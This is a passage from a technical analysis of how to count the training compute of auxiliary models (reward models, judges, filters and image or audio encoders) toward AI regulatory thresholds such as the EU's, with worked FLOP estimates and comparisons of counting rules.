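For reward models, Erben and colleagues have the better argument. A typical reward model gives one score for helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness together, and a developer has no principled way to say which part of a forward pass served harmlessness. Some training doesn't fit neatly under either capability or safety. In the first stage of *Thomson*, the developers trained the model to follow a constitution, a written set of values, and used a judge model to discard evasive or outdated answers. The model moved a long way towards those values on the developers' own measure. Its general capability changed by no more than a point, and its rate of refusing unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage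 points. The judge served neither capability nor safety in any obvious way, but a developer who wanted an exemption could probably have made a plausible case for one.

Filters are easier to decide on. A classifier that removes only abuse material from a web crawl does not improve the model's skill at mathematics or programming, so leaving it out is consistent with the European Commission's general rule, which concerns compute that contributes to capabilities. Step 5 goes no further than this. Refusal training, however, counts in the EU because it updates the main model's own weights.

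The deterrent is also weaker than it seems, because counting safety work changes a developer's obligations only if the model would otherwise finish just below a threshold. Other developers would only have to report a higher compute figure.

The following table applies the three approaches to the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Five-step procedure |
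|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's open encoder, built into the main model: earlier training | Counted | Exempt | Counted |
| Frozen reward model: own training | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Frozen reward model: scoring fresh rollouts | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reward model: retraining during reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Judge scoring stored answers for non-public data | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
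| Quality filter run over non-public training data | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Filter that removes only abuse material | Not counted | Exempt | Not counted |

### Whether a fuller count is a better measure of capability

The strongest reason to count auxiliary models is that thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability. In a joint 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that compute was becoming a less reliable proxy. When the EU drafted the AI Act, they wrote, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably meant a stronger model. Developers have since come to depend on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which a simple sum of pretraining and post-training can miss. A count that omits these therefore covers a shrinking part of what makes a model capable.

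They argued that the quality of a reward model's scores determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. They gave the example of OpenAI's system, one of those that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI researchers gave much of the credit to a "universal verifier" and to reward models. The essay described the compute for training and running such models as invisible to regulation. That is overstated for the EU, which exempts only the compute for training them, but it is a fair description of Epoch AI's own totals, which add pretraining to post-training and leave out ancillary work such as generating synthetic data.

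The same essay gives a reason to doubt that adding more kinds of compute to the total would help much. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was, in the essay's view, built on GPT-4o. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the essay guesses that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If one operation can be worth many times more than another, adding verifier operations to pretraining operations makes the total more complete but not necessarily a better predictor of capability. The essay concedes that nobody understands well how much each use of compute contributes or how the uses interact.

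**The attribution objection.** Erben and colleagues argue against counting the training of auxiliary models. They write that, even with complete records, it would be extremely hard to work out how much the compute spent on an auxiliary model had improved the data it produced. Even if someone measured the improvement, there would still be no accepted way to convert it into a share of the FLOP.

This is a good argument against weighting compute by its effect, but a weak one against adding it up. Nobody attributes capability to individual pretraining tokens either, and developers count the useless web pages along with the useful ones. The objection is stronger for inherited compute, where a small, brief use of an auxiliary model could add the entire pretraining compute of a large language model to the total. For the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter reward model discussed earlier, inherited compute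 was 450 times the running compute, and all of it could not plausibly have passed into the main model through a series of scores.

Counting is also difficult in practice when the auxiliary model belongs to another company. *It's All Training* describes small models fine-tuned on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the developers' text collection. It reports 81,264 calls to Gemini and 133 million output tokens but no compute for them, because the developers' own hardware did none of that work. Casper and colleagues would accept a compute estimate based on context and market prices. They also recommend a separate threshold for money spent, because a developer knows what it paid for the calls even if it can't find out the model's size.

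Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, recommended counting only pretraining compute, which would leave out nearly everything discussed here. They argued that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, are based on pretraining compute. They also thought fine-tuning compute was too small to matter, usually about 1 percent of pretraining compute and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. They added that repeated measurement would be a burden, because many companies fine-tune the same model many times.

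The point about size is weaker now. A Joint Research Centre study that Heim co-wrote a year later cites a post-training share of about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The point about burden doesn't apply to a reward model that the original developer runs before release on hardware it already monitors. The point about scaling laws still holds, because nobody knows what a verifier's operations are worth.

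Heim and Koessler's more lasting argument is that a threshold should serve as a first filter, picking out models for closer examination, after which evaluations should decide what the developer has to do. Such a filter can be rough. Pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a 10 percent omission equaled less than a month of growth. This is a good reason not to spend weeks refining the figure for a small classifier, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is within 10 percent of the threshold. The filter also only works if developers near the threshold count compute in the same way.

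### Exclusions and gaming

Casper and colleagues want to count everything, mainly because developers could shift compute into any category left uncounted. They would include data curation, teacher models and abandoned branches of a project, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidance for omitting some of these. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under 6 million dollars for it, but that figure excluded the development of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. The example shows how much a narrow account can leave out, though DeepSeek was reporting a cost and had no legal threshold to avoid.

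How much compute a count misses by leaving out a reward model depends on the reward model's design. *RLBFF* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models on human feedback, lists the compute for each model in hours on a machine with eight H100s. Reward models that only output a number took 24 to 30 hours to train, and a generative one took 512 hours. The researchers then aligned another model, which took 864 hours. Leaving out the reward model's training would omit about 3 percent of the combined time for a reward model that only outputs a number and 37 percent for the generative one. Both shares would be far smaller if the total included the aligned model's pretraining.

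Counting everything also means counting the attempts that a developer discarded. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, reports that training one with 8 billion parameters took 64 processor-hours for each pass over the data. A reinforcement learning run took two days on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours, so a reward model trained for one pass added about 8 percent. But the project trained around 120 reward models of that size, which would take as much compute as about ten reinforcement learning runs even with a single pass each. Those models were trained for research, not to build a product. A developer who trained as many candidates and kept one would get very different totals depending on whether the other 119 counted.

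Even so, reward models are a poor place to hide compute, because an ordinary reward model passes on only one score for a whole rollout. A teacher model in distillation can pass on a full set of probabilities for every token. A developer therefore can't move a large part of pretraining into a reward model and expect the main model to be as capable. Generative verifiers need closer scrutiny because they can be as large as the main model and a developer can train the main model on the reasoning they write. Merging a verifier's weights into the main model would transfer much more, but the released model would then contain those weights, so step 1 would count all the compute used to train them.

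## Measuring one auxiliary model: its own training, its inherited base and its shared use

Turning a copy of a 405-billion-parameter main model into a reward model takes about 0.013 percent as much compute as pretraining the main model. The copy also inherits the compute from that pretraining run. A developer who combines the two amounts can double the main model's total by mistake, so it is safer to measure them separately and then decide what to add.

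### The steps

The same steps work for any auxiliary model:

1. List every stage of training after the starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which the auxiliary model began). Include repeated rounds, and any runs whose weights the developer averaged into the final version.
2. Estimate the FLOP for each stage, from parameters and tokens or from chip time. The sum is the own training compute.
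3. Identify the exact pretrained model it started from and estimate the compute that trained that model. This is the inherited compute, which is zero for an auxiliary model trained from scratch.
4. List the main models it served. For each one, note the stages in which the auxiliary model ran and how many tokens it processed. This gives the running compute.
5. Write down own, inherited and running compute as three figures, with the method and likely error of each. Only then apply a counting rule.

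The first step is easy to get wrong when the auxiliary model was trained by reinforcement learning, because the count must include the text the model wrote during training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on a language model from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a generative verifier with 22 billion active parameters, which Nvidia calls a generative reward model. In each batch the verifier wrote eight judgements on each of 128 prompts and then learned from them. Writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning takes another 6. If a judgement averages 5,000 tokens, one batch takes about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, and a thousand batches take 9 × 10^20. Leaving out the writing would lower the total by a quarter. Nvidia also showed the verifier each pair of answers in both orders, so there were twice as many training examples as pairs.

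Running compute depends on how many judgements the developer requested, which can't be worked out from the number of rollouts alone. For Nano, Nvidia sampled 16 answers per prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so Nvidia compared each answer only with the next one, and the last with the first, which took 16.

The names of training stages can also mislead readers about where a reward model was used. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger model that had a final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nvidia used the reward model in that stage and throughout an earlier, broader reinforcement learning stage, so a count based on the final stage alone would be too low.

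Sometimes an auxiliary model helps train a model other than the main one. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a reward model scores the answers of an "alignment teacher", a model trained to be good at chat so that others can learn from it. This scoring is part of the teacher's training. The European Commission exempts the training of parent models used in distillation, so a provider in the EU probably doesn't have to count the scoring if the main model learns from the teacher by distillation.

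### A reward model that starts from the main model

Suppose a main model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. The developer copies it and trains the copy as a reward model on one million comparisons, each with two answers of 1,000 tokens. That makes 2 billion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 2 billion ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer then uses the reward model to pick the best of 20 answers to each of one million prompts, again at 1,000 tokens per answer. This takes 2 × 405 billion × 20 billion, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

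| Cost of the reward model | FLOP | Share of the main model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | 4.9 × 10^21 | 0.013% |
| Running compute | 1.6 × 10^22 | 0.043% |
| Inherited compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 100% |

The main model in this example has the size and pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail to test the other assumptions. Meta trained its reward model on top of the pretrained checkpoint, as in the example. Answers in Meta's comparison data averaged 284 tokens, or 1,042 with the prompt and earlier conversation included. Processing two answers separately, each with its context, would therefore take about 2,080 tokens, close to the 2,000 assumed here.

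Meta placed the prompt and its answers in a single row, so the model processed the shared conversation only once. That reduces the count to about 1,330 tokens per comparison and the training compute to 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting only the answers would still miss more than half of the tokens.

Repeated training, by contrast, raises the figure. Meta trained a reward model in each of six post-training rounds, using all the comparisons available at the time. If the data grew evenly to one million comparisons, the six rounds together processed 3.5 times the final dataset, which raises the example's own training compute to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta also averaged the weights of models from different experiments, including at the reward model stage. Every run used in an average counts toward own training compute, so averaging four equal runs would multiply the figure by four. Even with both adjustments,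 the total is less than 0.2 percent of the main model's pretraining compute.

The reward model's inherited pretraining compute counts only once, because the developer pretrained the model once and copying the weights took almost no computation. Counting it again would raise the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The main model's total already includes the pretraining, so the reward model can add at most its own training and running compute. Under the EU exemption, the provider can also leave out the reward model's training compute.

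Erben and colleagues apply the same principle to merged models, where a developer trains several specialists from one base and combines their weights. Suppose the base took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and each of two specialists took another 10^24. The merged model's total is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the base counts once. Adding the two specialists' totals, each with the base included, would give 6.2 × 10^25.

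An auxiliary model built on a shared base can still take a lot of training of its own. Meta made a "code expert" by branching off from the main pretraining run and continuing on one trillion tokens, mostly of code. The expert helped Meta collect human annotations and produced candidate answers to coding prompts. If it had all 405 billion parameters, the training after the branch took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 500 times as much as the reward model in the example and about 6 percent of the main model's pretraining. Although this training looks like pretraining, all of it counts as the expert's own, and only the compute from before the branch is inherited.

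### When the base is a different model

If the auxiliary model started from another model, the main model's total doesn't already include the inherited compute. The developer can add all of it, divide it among the models that benefited, or leave it out and report it on a separate line. The last option is usually best for a reward model, a verifier or a filter, since the base's weights don't end up in the main model.

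*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a reward model with 550 billion total parameters and 55 billion active, the same as the main model. The matching size suggests, but doesn't prove, that Nvidia trained the reward model from one of Ultra's own checkpoints. If so, the compute it inherited is already counted in Ultra's total. Nvidia later trained a new variant of that reward model for Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning. Unless those models also descend from Ultra, the inherited compute would add to their totals, probably by a large amount.

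The developer has the records in this case, so it can state an exact figure. It should also say whether training began from the earlier reward model or from Ultra itself, since that determines whether the earlier reward training is inherited. If a developer pretrains a base only to turn it into one auxiliary model, the pretraining is better treated as part of that model's own training compute. Otherwise, a developer could label almost all the compute used to build a purpose-built reward model as inherited.

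The reward models for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, and the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), all started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pretraining this base, which has 22 billion active parameters, would have taken about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 36 trillion tokens. Counting that compute toward each main model would bring each one almost halfway to the EU threshold before its own training is counted. Casper and colleagues would exclude this compute under their exemption for open resources.

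The seller of a bought model may not disclose its training compute. If the model has public benchmark scores, Epoch AI estimates the compute by fitting a curve of score against training compute for models with known values of both, then reading off the compute that matches the model's score. The result can be very rough. Epoch AI's two lower confidence grades allow for errors of a factor of 10 and a factor of about 31 in either direction. An order-of-magnitude estimate is enough if the figure stays on a separate line. A buyer who intends to build the weights into the main model needs a more accurate figure and should ask the seller for it before signing the contract.

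When weights from several separately trained models enter the main model, the sources disagree about whether to add up the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model that combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. They would count only the largest single contribution, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the 10^26 total, though they concede that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The European Commission instead asks providers to include the compute used to train the combined weights, so a provider in the EU should report the sum.

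### One auxiliary model, several main models

Several main models can also share the compute of one auxiliary model. Suppose a judge model uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP to score a private dataset, and the developer trains models A, B and C on the result, releasing them in that order. The developer can count the full amount toward each model, split it equally, or count it all toward the first. All figures in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

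| Model | Without the judge | Full charge to each | Equal split | Charge to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| B | 9.5 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 21.2 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

If the judge's full compute is added to each model's figure, the figures sum to more than the 21.8 × 10^24 operations the developer performed, because the judge's work is counted three times. But no model's figure changes when the developer releases another, so this is the method to use for a threshold filing, provided that the rule counts the judge's compute at all.

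The shares in an **equal split** add up to the right total, but the method suits energy accounts better than thresholds. In this example, model A's count would fall from 10.3 to 9.9 once the other two models appeared. Equal shares are also arbitrary if model C trained on only a small part of the dataset. Where logs show how much each model used, it is better to split in proportion to use.

**Charging the first model** also gives the right sum, and the figures never need revising. It works well for budgeting how much more compute B takes, given that the scored dataset already exists. It works poorly for thresholds because the result depends on the order of release. If the developer released C first, C would carry the charge at 2.6 and all three models would stay below 10.

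### When only GPU hours are known

Research papers and internal logs often give an auxiliary model's compute only in GPU hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. The hardware formula converts these to FLOP, but utilisation is usually a guess, so the result is best given as a range.

Training the generative reward model in *RLBFF* took 512 hours on a machine with eight H100s, or 4,096 GPU hours. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, that is 4.4 to 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure could be lower if the model spent much of that time writing judgements, because utilisation is usually lower when generating text than when training on it. At 10 percent utilisation, the estimate falls to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. These figures exclude the compute inherited from the base model, which has to be estimated separately.

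The auxiliary model's compute is harder to measure when it ran on the same processors as the main model. Erben and colleagues point out that current tools can't measure utilisation separately for several processes on one GPU. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest number format if the processes use different ones. This tends to overestimate the compute. A developer that knows the token counts can calculate each model's FLOP from its parameters and tokens, then divide the hardware total in the same ratio. For example, if the calculation gives nine operations in the main model for every one in the reward model, a tenth of the total goes to the reward model.

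Without token counts, the hours for the whole job give an upper limit on the auxiliary model's compute. That limit may be enough, because the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change a model's total by less than 5 percent, although its examples are minor operations inside a network, not whole auxiliary models. The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties as well as the method, so a provider that relies on an upper limit should record the hours, the assumed utilisation and which models shared the processors.

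## Image and audio encoders trained separately

A widely used kind of image encoder took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, or 0.25 percent of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Two much larger encoders, Perception Encoder and DINOv3, took between 1.5 and 4 percent of the threshold. An encoder's weights ship with the main model, so all of this compute counts toward the main model's total. The estimate is easy to get wrong because an encoder's tokens are pieces of images or sound, and its training usually involves other networks that the developer discards.

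### How developers train encoders

Most image encoders are *Vision Transformers*. They cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and process the vectors much as a language model processes tokens.

*Contrastive training* uses images with captions, usually from the web. An image tower, which will become the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and a separate text tower does the same for each caption. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and pushes the others apart. OpenAI's CLIP made this approach popular. Google's SigLIP encoders changed it by training the towers to classify every possible pairing of an image and a caption in a batch as matching or not (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). A batch of 32,000 captioned images gives about a billion pairings, but each takes only a comparison of two vectors, so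 nearly all the compute is in the towers.

*Self-supervised training* needs no captions. In Meta's DINO method, a student network receives cropped parts of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a larger part. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier weights. Passing many crops of each image through the network adds compute per image, but it can produce higher accuracy in less training time. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, a model trained on two large and ten small crops per image reached 74.6 percent accuracy in 24 hours, compared with 72.5 percent after 46 hours using only the two large crops.

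Audio encoders often come from speech recognition models. OpenAI's Whisper has an encoder that turns a recording into vectors and a decoder that writes the transcript from them. Developers of audio language models keep only the encoder. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), which describes fine-tuning the encoder to handle other sounds as well. Alibaba instead trained a similar encoder from scratch for Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, images, audio and video. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) puts the training data at 20 million hours, about 30 times as much as Whisper's.

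### Connecting the encoder to the language model

Developers usually connect the encoder to the language model with a *projector*, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model requires. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a simple example, a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity. A downloaded SigLIP encoder turns each image into 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers, and a projector with about 13 million parameters converts them to vectors of 2,048 numbers. The developers kept the encoder frozen by default, which halved the memory needed for intermediate results.

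Other developers keep training the encoder along with the language model. The South Korean model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) has an encoder with the same architecture as the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Its developers left the encoder unfrozen throughout so that it would learn Korean material. Experiments on whether freezing is better have given mixed results, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026). In that paper's own comparison, further training of the already strong encoder from Google's Gemma 4 greatly improved the model's vectors for multimodal tasks such as search.

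Freezing the encoder affects how much compute it uses during the main model's training, but not whether its earlier training counts.

### Models trained on every kind of input from the start

Some models have no separately trained encoder. Most of the Gemma 4 family have frozen encoders, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that takes in raw image patches and 40-millisecond slices of audio. A single 35-million-parameter layer replaces the 550-million-parameter image encoder used in the larger models, so the language model has to learn to do the rest of the encoding. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports evidence that it does. The model's early and middle layers behave like an encoder, and its answers depend strongly on the computation at the image positions up to about layer 22.

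When a model learns to process images during its main training run, the ordinary count of parameters and tokens already includes the compute for that learning. This is a good reason to count separately trained encoders too. Otherwise, a developer could lower a model's reported compute by moving the same learning into an earlier run.

The label "natively multimodal" doesn't show whether a model's encoder was trained separately. Google uses it for all Gemma 4 models, including those with frozen encoders. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes another "native" model that was trained on a mix of images and text throughout pretraining, but its encoder started with weights from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

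The Chinese company Moonshot AI has used both approaches in its open-weight Kimi models. Its announcement of Kimi K2.5 calls it a native multimodal model and describes about 15 trillion tokens of continued pretraining on images and text. But *Kimi K2.5*, a set of reading notes on the technical report, says the model's image encoder started from SigLIP. For the later Kimi K3, Moonshot trained a 401-million-parameter encoder from scratch to help predict the next token. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on that release, reports that encoders started from SigLIP had caused frequent spikes in the size of the training updates, and that the new encoder did equally well on vision tests. A developer that trains a new encoder entirely within the main run has no compute from earlier encoder training to add to the total.

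### Estimating an image encoder

The shortcut for language models also works for image encoders if patches take the place of text tokens:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × image views × patches per view

An *image view* is one showing of an image during training, so an image that the encoder sees four times counts as four views. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), the original SigLIP paper, gives the figures for an encoder of about 0.4 billion parameters. It trained on 40 billion views, each with 256 patches:

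6 × 0.4 billion × 40 billion × 256 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The SigLIP run behind Kimi K2.5's encoder took 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 32 billion active parameters, so the SigLIP run adds less than 1 percent to that stage. However, it is a quarter of the EU's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. A language model that took 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train would pass that criterion once the developer attached this encoder. The narrower definition of compute that applies at that level covers updates to the model's parameters, which would then include the encoder's.

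An encoder alone can exceed 10^23 FLOP without being presumed general-purpose, because it outputs vectors and not language, images or video.

The number of patches per view depends on the image resolution, which often changes during training. The SigLIP developers made higher-resolution versions by training on 5 billion more views at the new size. The version in VectraYX-Vision-1B uses 729 patches per view, so the extra training adds about 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP and brings the encoder's total to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

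The uncertainty is greater for Perception Encoder, a family from Meta. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the largest version, with 1.88 billion parameters in its image tower, was trained on 86 billion views. The resolution rose in five steps, from 49 patches per view to 1,024, but the paper doesn't give the number of views at each step for this version. If the views were divided equally among the steps, the average would be 405 patches and the total 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A smaller test run, which the paper describes fully, used mostly low-resolution views and averaged only about 151 patches. With that average, the largest version's total would be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the final resolution for every view would give 10^24 FLOP, which is much too high.

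**Dataset size.** Papers that compare encoders often list the number of distinct images instead of the number of views. Perception Encoder's dataset has 5.4 billion image-caption pairs, so using that number as the view count would make the compute estimate about 16 times too low. The same comparison tables list InternVL-C, whose image encoder is InternViT-6B, with 5.5 billion parameters and 5 billion pairs. One pass over that data at 256 patches per image would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is best treated as a minimum.

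**Crops.** Self-supervised encoders need a count of all the crops. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter encoder that saw two large crops of 256 patches and eight small ones of 49 patches from each image. That is 904 patches per image, or 3.7 million in each batch of 4,096 images. The developers trained for a million batches:

6 × 6.7 billion × 3.7 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The teacher also processed the large crops. Its weights are an average of the student's, so it needs only a forward pass, which adds 2 × 6.7 billion × 2.1 trillion, or about 0.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

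The run's chip time, 61,440 H100-hours, provides a check on this estimate. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, the estimate including the teacher would require about 81 percent utilisation, well above the typical 30 to 50 percent. It would require only about 40 percent at the peak 8-bit speed, so the developers probably did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format. Assuming 16-bit format and 40 percent utilisation would give about half the true figure.

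The whole DINOv3 project used roughly 9 million GPU hours, almost 150 times as many as this run. If the GPUs were all H100s running at 30 to 50 percent of their 16-bit peak, the project used about 1.0 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's exemption for research and failed experiments therefore affects the compute count here far more than the method of counting crops does.

When an encoder keeps training alongside the language model, the shortcut for estimating the main model's compute can miss the encoder's share. Encoders often process more patches than they pass on as tokens. For example, a small network in Youtu-VL 2.0 merges each square of four patches into one token. If its encoder has 0.4 billion parameters and 15 percent of the model's 15.2 trillion training tokens were image tokens, the encoder would have processed 9.1 trillion patches, using 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. This is nearly as much as the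 original SigLIP run, and about 6 percent of the compute for the language model's roughly 4 billion active parameters.

### Estimating an audio encoder

For audio, the number of tokens is the length of the recordings in seconds multiplied by the encoder's tokens per second. The Qwen3-Omni encoder has about 0.6 billion parameters and produces 12.5 tokens per second, so 20 million hours of audio contain 900 billion tokens. One pass over them takes about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

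The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the same encoder training stage as Qwen3-Omni's but reports about 40 million hours of speech, so the compute may be twice as high. The number of passes over the data is also uncertain, but even ten passes over 40 million hours would take less than 1 percent of 10^25 FLOP.

Alibaba trained the newer Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder on 40 million hours of audio and halved the token rate to one per 160 milliseconds, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The two changes cancel out, so the total is again 900 billion tokens.

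Transcribing the audio may have taken more compute than training the encoder. Alibaba transcribed those 40 million hours with its Qwen3-ASR speech recogniser. If it used the 1.7-billion-parameter version at 12.5 tokens per second of audio, the forward passes took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly twice as much as a single training pass for a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder. The EU's rule on non-public synthetic data appears to cover machine-written transcripts, in which case this compute counts too.

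### Estimates from disclosed figures

The table covers one training run for each encoder and leaves out failed runs, later joint training and the compute used to write captions or transcripts. The last column gives the compute for the other networks in the same run.

| Encoder | Basis of the estimate | Encoder FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 0.4 billion parameters | 40 billion views, 256 patches | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.25% | Text tower: 0.6 × 10^22 |
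| SigLIP 2, 1 billion parameters | 40 billion views, 256 patches | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.6% | Text tower: 0.6 × 10^22; decoder extra |
| Perception Encoder, 1.88 billion parameters | 86 billion views, average of 151 to 405 patches assumed | 1.5–3.9 × 10^23 | 1.5–3.9% | Text tower: 1.7 × 10^22 |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion parameters | 3.7 trillion patches | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5% | Teacher: 0.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-Omni audio, 0.6 billion parameters | 20 million hours, one pass assumed | 3.2 × 10^21 | 0.03% | Decoder: unknown |

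Google's report on Gemma 4 gives the sizes of the model's encoders but not their training data. If the 550-million-parameter image encoder was trained on as many patches as SigLIP, its training took about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is only a guess based on a similar design, so a developer with access to the training records should use those instead.

### The discarded text tower

A language model that takes its image encoder from a contrastive training run normally doesn't use the text tower trained with it. None of the tower's weights end up in the released model, so a developer might treat the tower as an auxiliary model and leave its training compute out of the count.

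The text tower's compute should count, because the image encoder couldn't have learned without it. Each update to the image tower depends on the vectors that the text tower produced for the captions, and the two networks adjust to each other throughout the run. Erben and colleagues would count both networks in a generative adversarial network for a similar reason. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on DINOv3's predecessor, likewise includes the text tower when comparing energy use. Retraining the largest DINOv2 encoder would take 9.7 megawatt-hours, compared with 118.9 for a large contrastive model and its text tower. The paper recommends self-supervised training for developers who want only visual features, and contrastive training for those who plan to reuse the text encoder.

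A provider in the EU could argue for a smaller figure under the exemption for training auxiliary models. The exemption might cover the text tower because, much like a reward model, it guides another network's training and is then discarded. The provider would then leave out the text tower's backward passes but still count its forward passes, because they helped to update the encoder. However, the exemption may not apply, because the text tower helped to train weights that are now part of the main model.

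The amounts are usually small. SigLIP's text tower is the same size as its 0.4-billion-parameter image tower but reads only 64 tokens per caption:

6 × 0.4 billion × 40 billion × 64 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

This adds 25 percent to the image tower's compute, but the added compute is only 0.06 percent of 10^25 FLOP. Leaving out the backward passes would cut that addition by two-thirds, so there is little reason to argue over whether the law requires counting them unless the model is very close to a threshold.

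The proportion can be much higher for small encoders. The smallest Perception Encoder has 0.09 billion parameters in its image tower and 0.31 billion in its text tower. Its first training stage used 49 patches per image and up to 32 tokens per caption, so the text tower could use more than twice as much compute as the image tower.

Developers sometimes discard other networks besides the text tower. SigLIP 2 also trains a decoder to write captions and locate objects from the encoder's output, and Google didn't release it. The decoder has half as many layers as the text tower and makes three predictions for each image. If each prediction is 64 tokens long, those layers add about 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP for the 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, and choosing each token from a vocabulary of 256,000 entries could take even more compute. In the last fifth of training, the encoder processes extra views for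 self-supervised learning, which adds at least another 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP, including the teacher's forward passes. Together with the text tower, these additions could more than double the basic estimate of 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

### An encoder that stays frozen

An encoder's earlier training counts in full under the EU rule on integrated weights because its weights are in the released model, even if the encoder stays fixed, like a tokenizer, throughout the main model's training. The Frontier Model Forum's joint-training test gives the same result for models such as Gemma 4, in which the language model trains on the frozen encoder's output.

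The encoder's forward passes during the main run also count, at 2 FLOP per parameter per patch, but they add little. Gemma 4's 550-million-parameter encoder uses about 1.1 × 10^9 FLOP per patch, while training the largest Gemma 4 language model takes about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the developer stores the encoder's output and reuses it when an image repeats, the forward pass for that image counts only once.

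A measurement of chip time can easily miss the larger part of an encoder's compute. The main run's logs include the encoder's forward passes but not its earlier training, which may have taken place years before on another company's chips. Whoever prepares the total has to add that training separately.

### A downloaded encoder

The same applies to a free encoder from another company. For a small model, training the encoder can take more compute than everything the developer ran. The SigLIP encoder in VectraYX-Vision-1B took about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The model's one-billion-parameter language model would have to train on about 5.5 trillion tokens to use as much.

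Research papers often leave out the compute used to pretrain encoders. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife photographs from camera traps, reports 0.19 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy for adapting a DINOv2 encoder. It excludes the energy used in pretraining because other developers did that work. Retraining the largest DINOv2 encoder would take about 50,000 times as much energy as the adaptation. Excluding pretraining makes sense in a study of what such a project requires of its users, but not when counting compute toward a threshold.

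The encoder may itself be distilled from a larger one. Meta also released smaller versions of DINOv3 distilled from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which served as the teacher. If the batches were the same size as before, training the 0.3-billion-parameter version took about 0.8 × 10^22 FLOP and running the teacher took 3.5 × 10^22. Several students shared the teacher's output, but a threshold count would include the full compute for running the teacher in each student's total. Under the EU's distillation exemption, a provider that uses the small encoder can probably leave out the 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the teacher.

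Deciding what to count is harder when the encoder comes from another multimodal model, as in Youtu-VL 2.0. If the earlier developer trained the encoder and a language model together, the language model's passes helped compute the encoder's updates, as a text tower's do, so the compute it spent on examples with images should also count. A language model with 30 billion active parameters and one trillion tokens of joint training would use 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about seven times as much as the SigLIP run. A company that downloads the encoder will rarely have the records to calculate how much of that total was spent on examples with images, so it should state an upper limit and explain what the limit covers.

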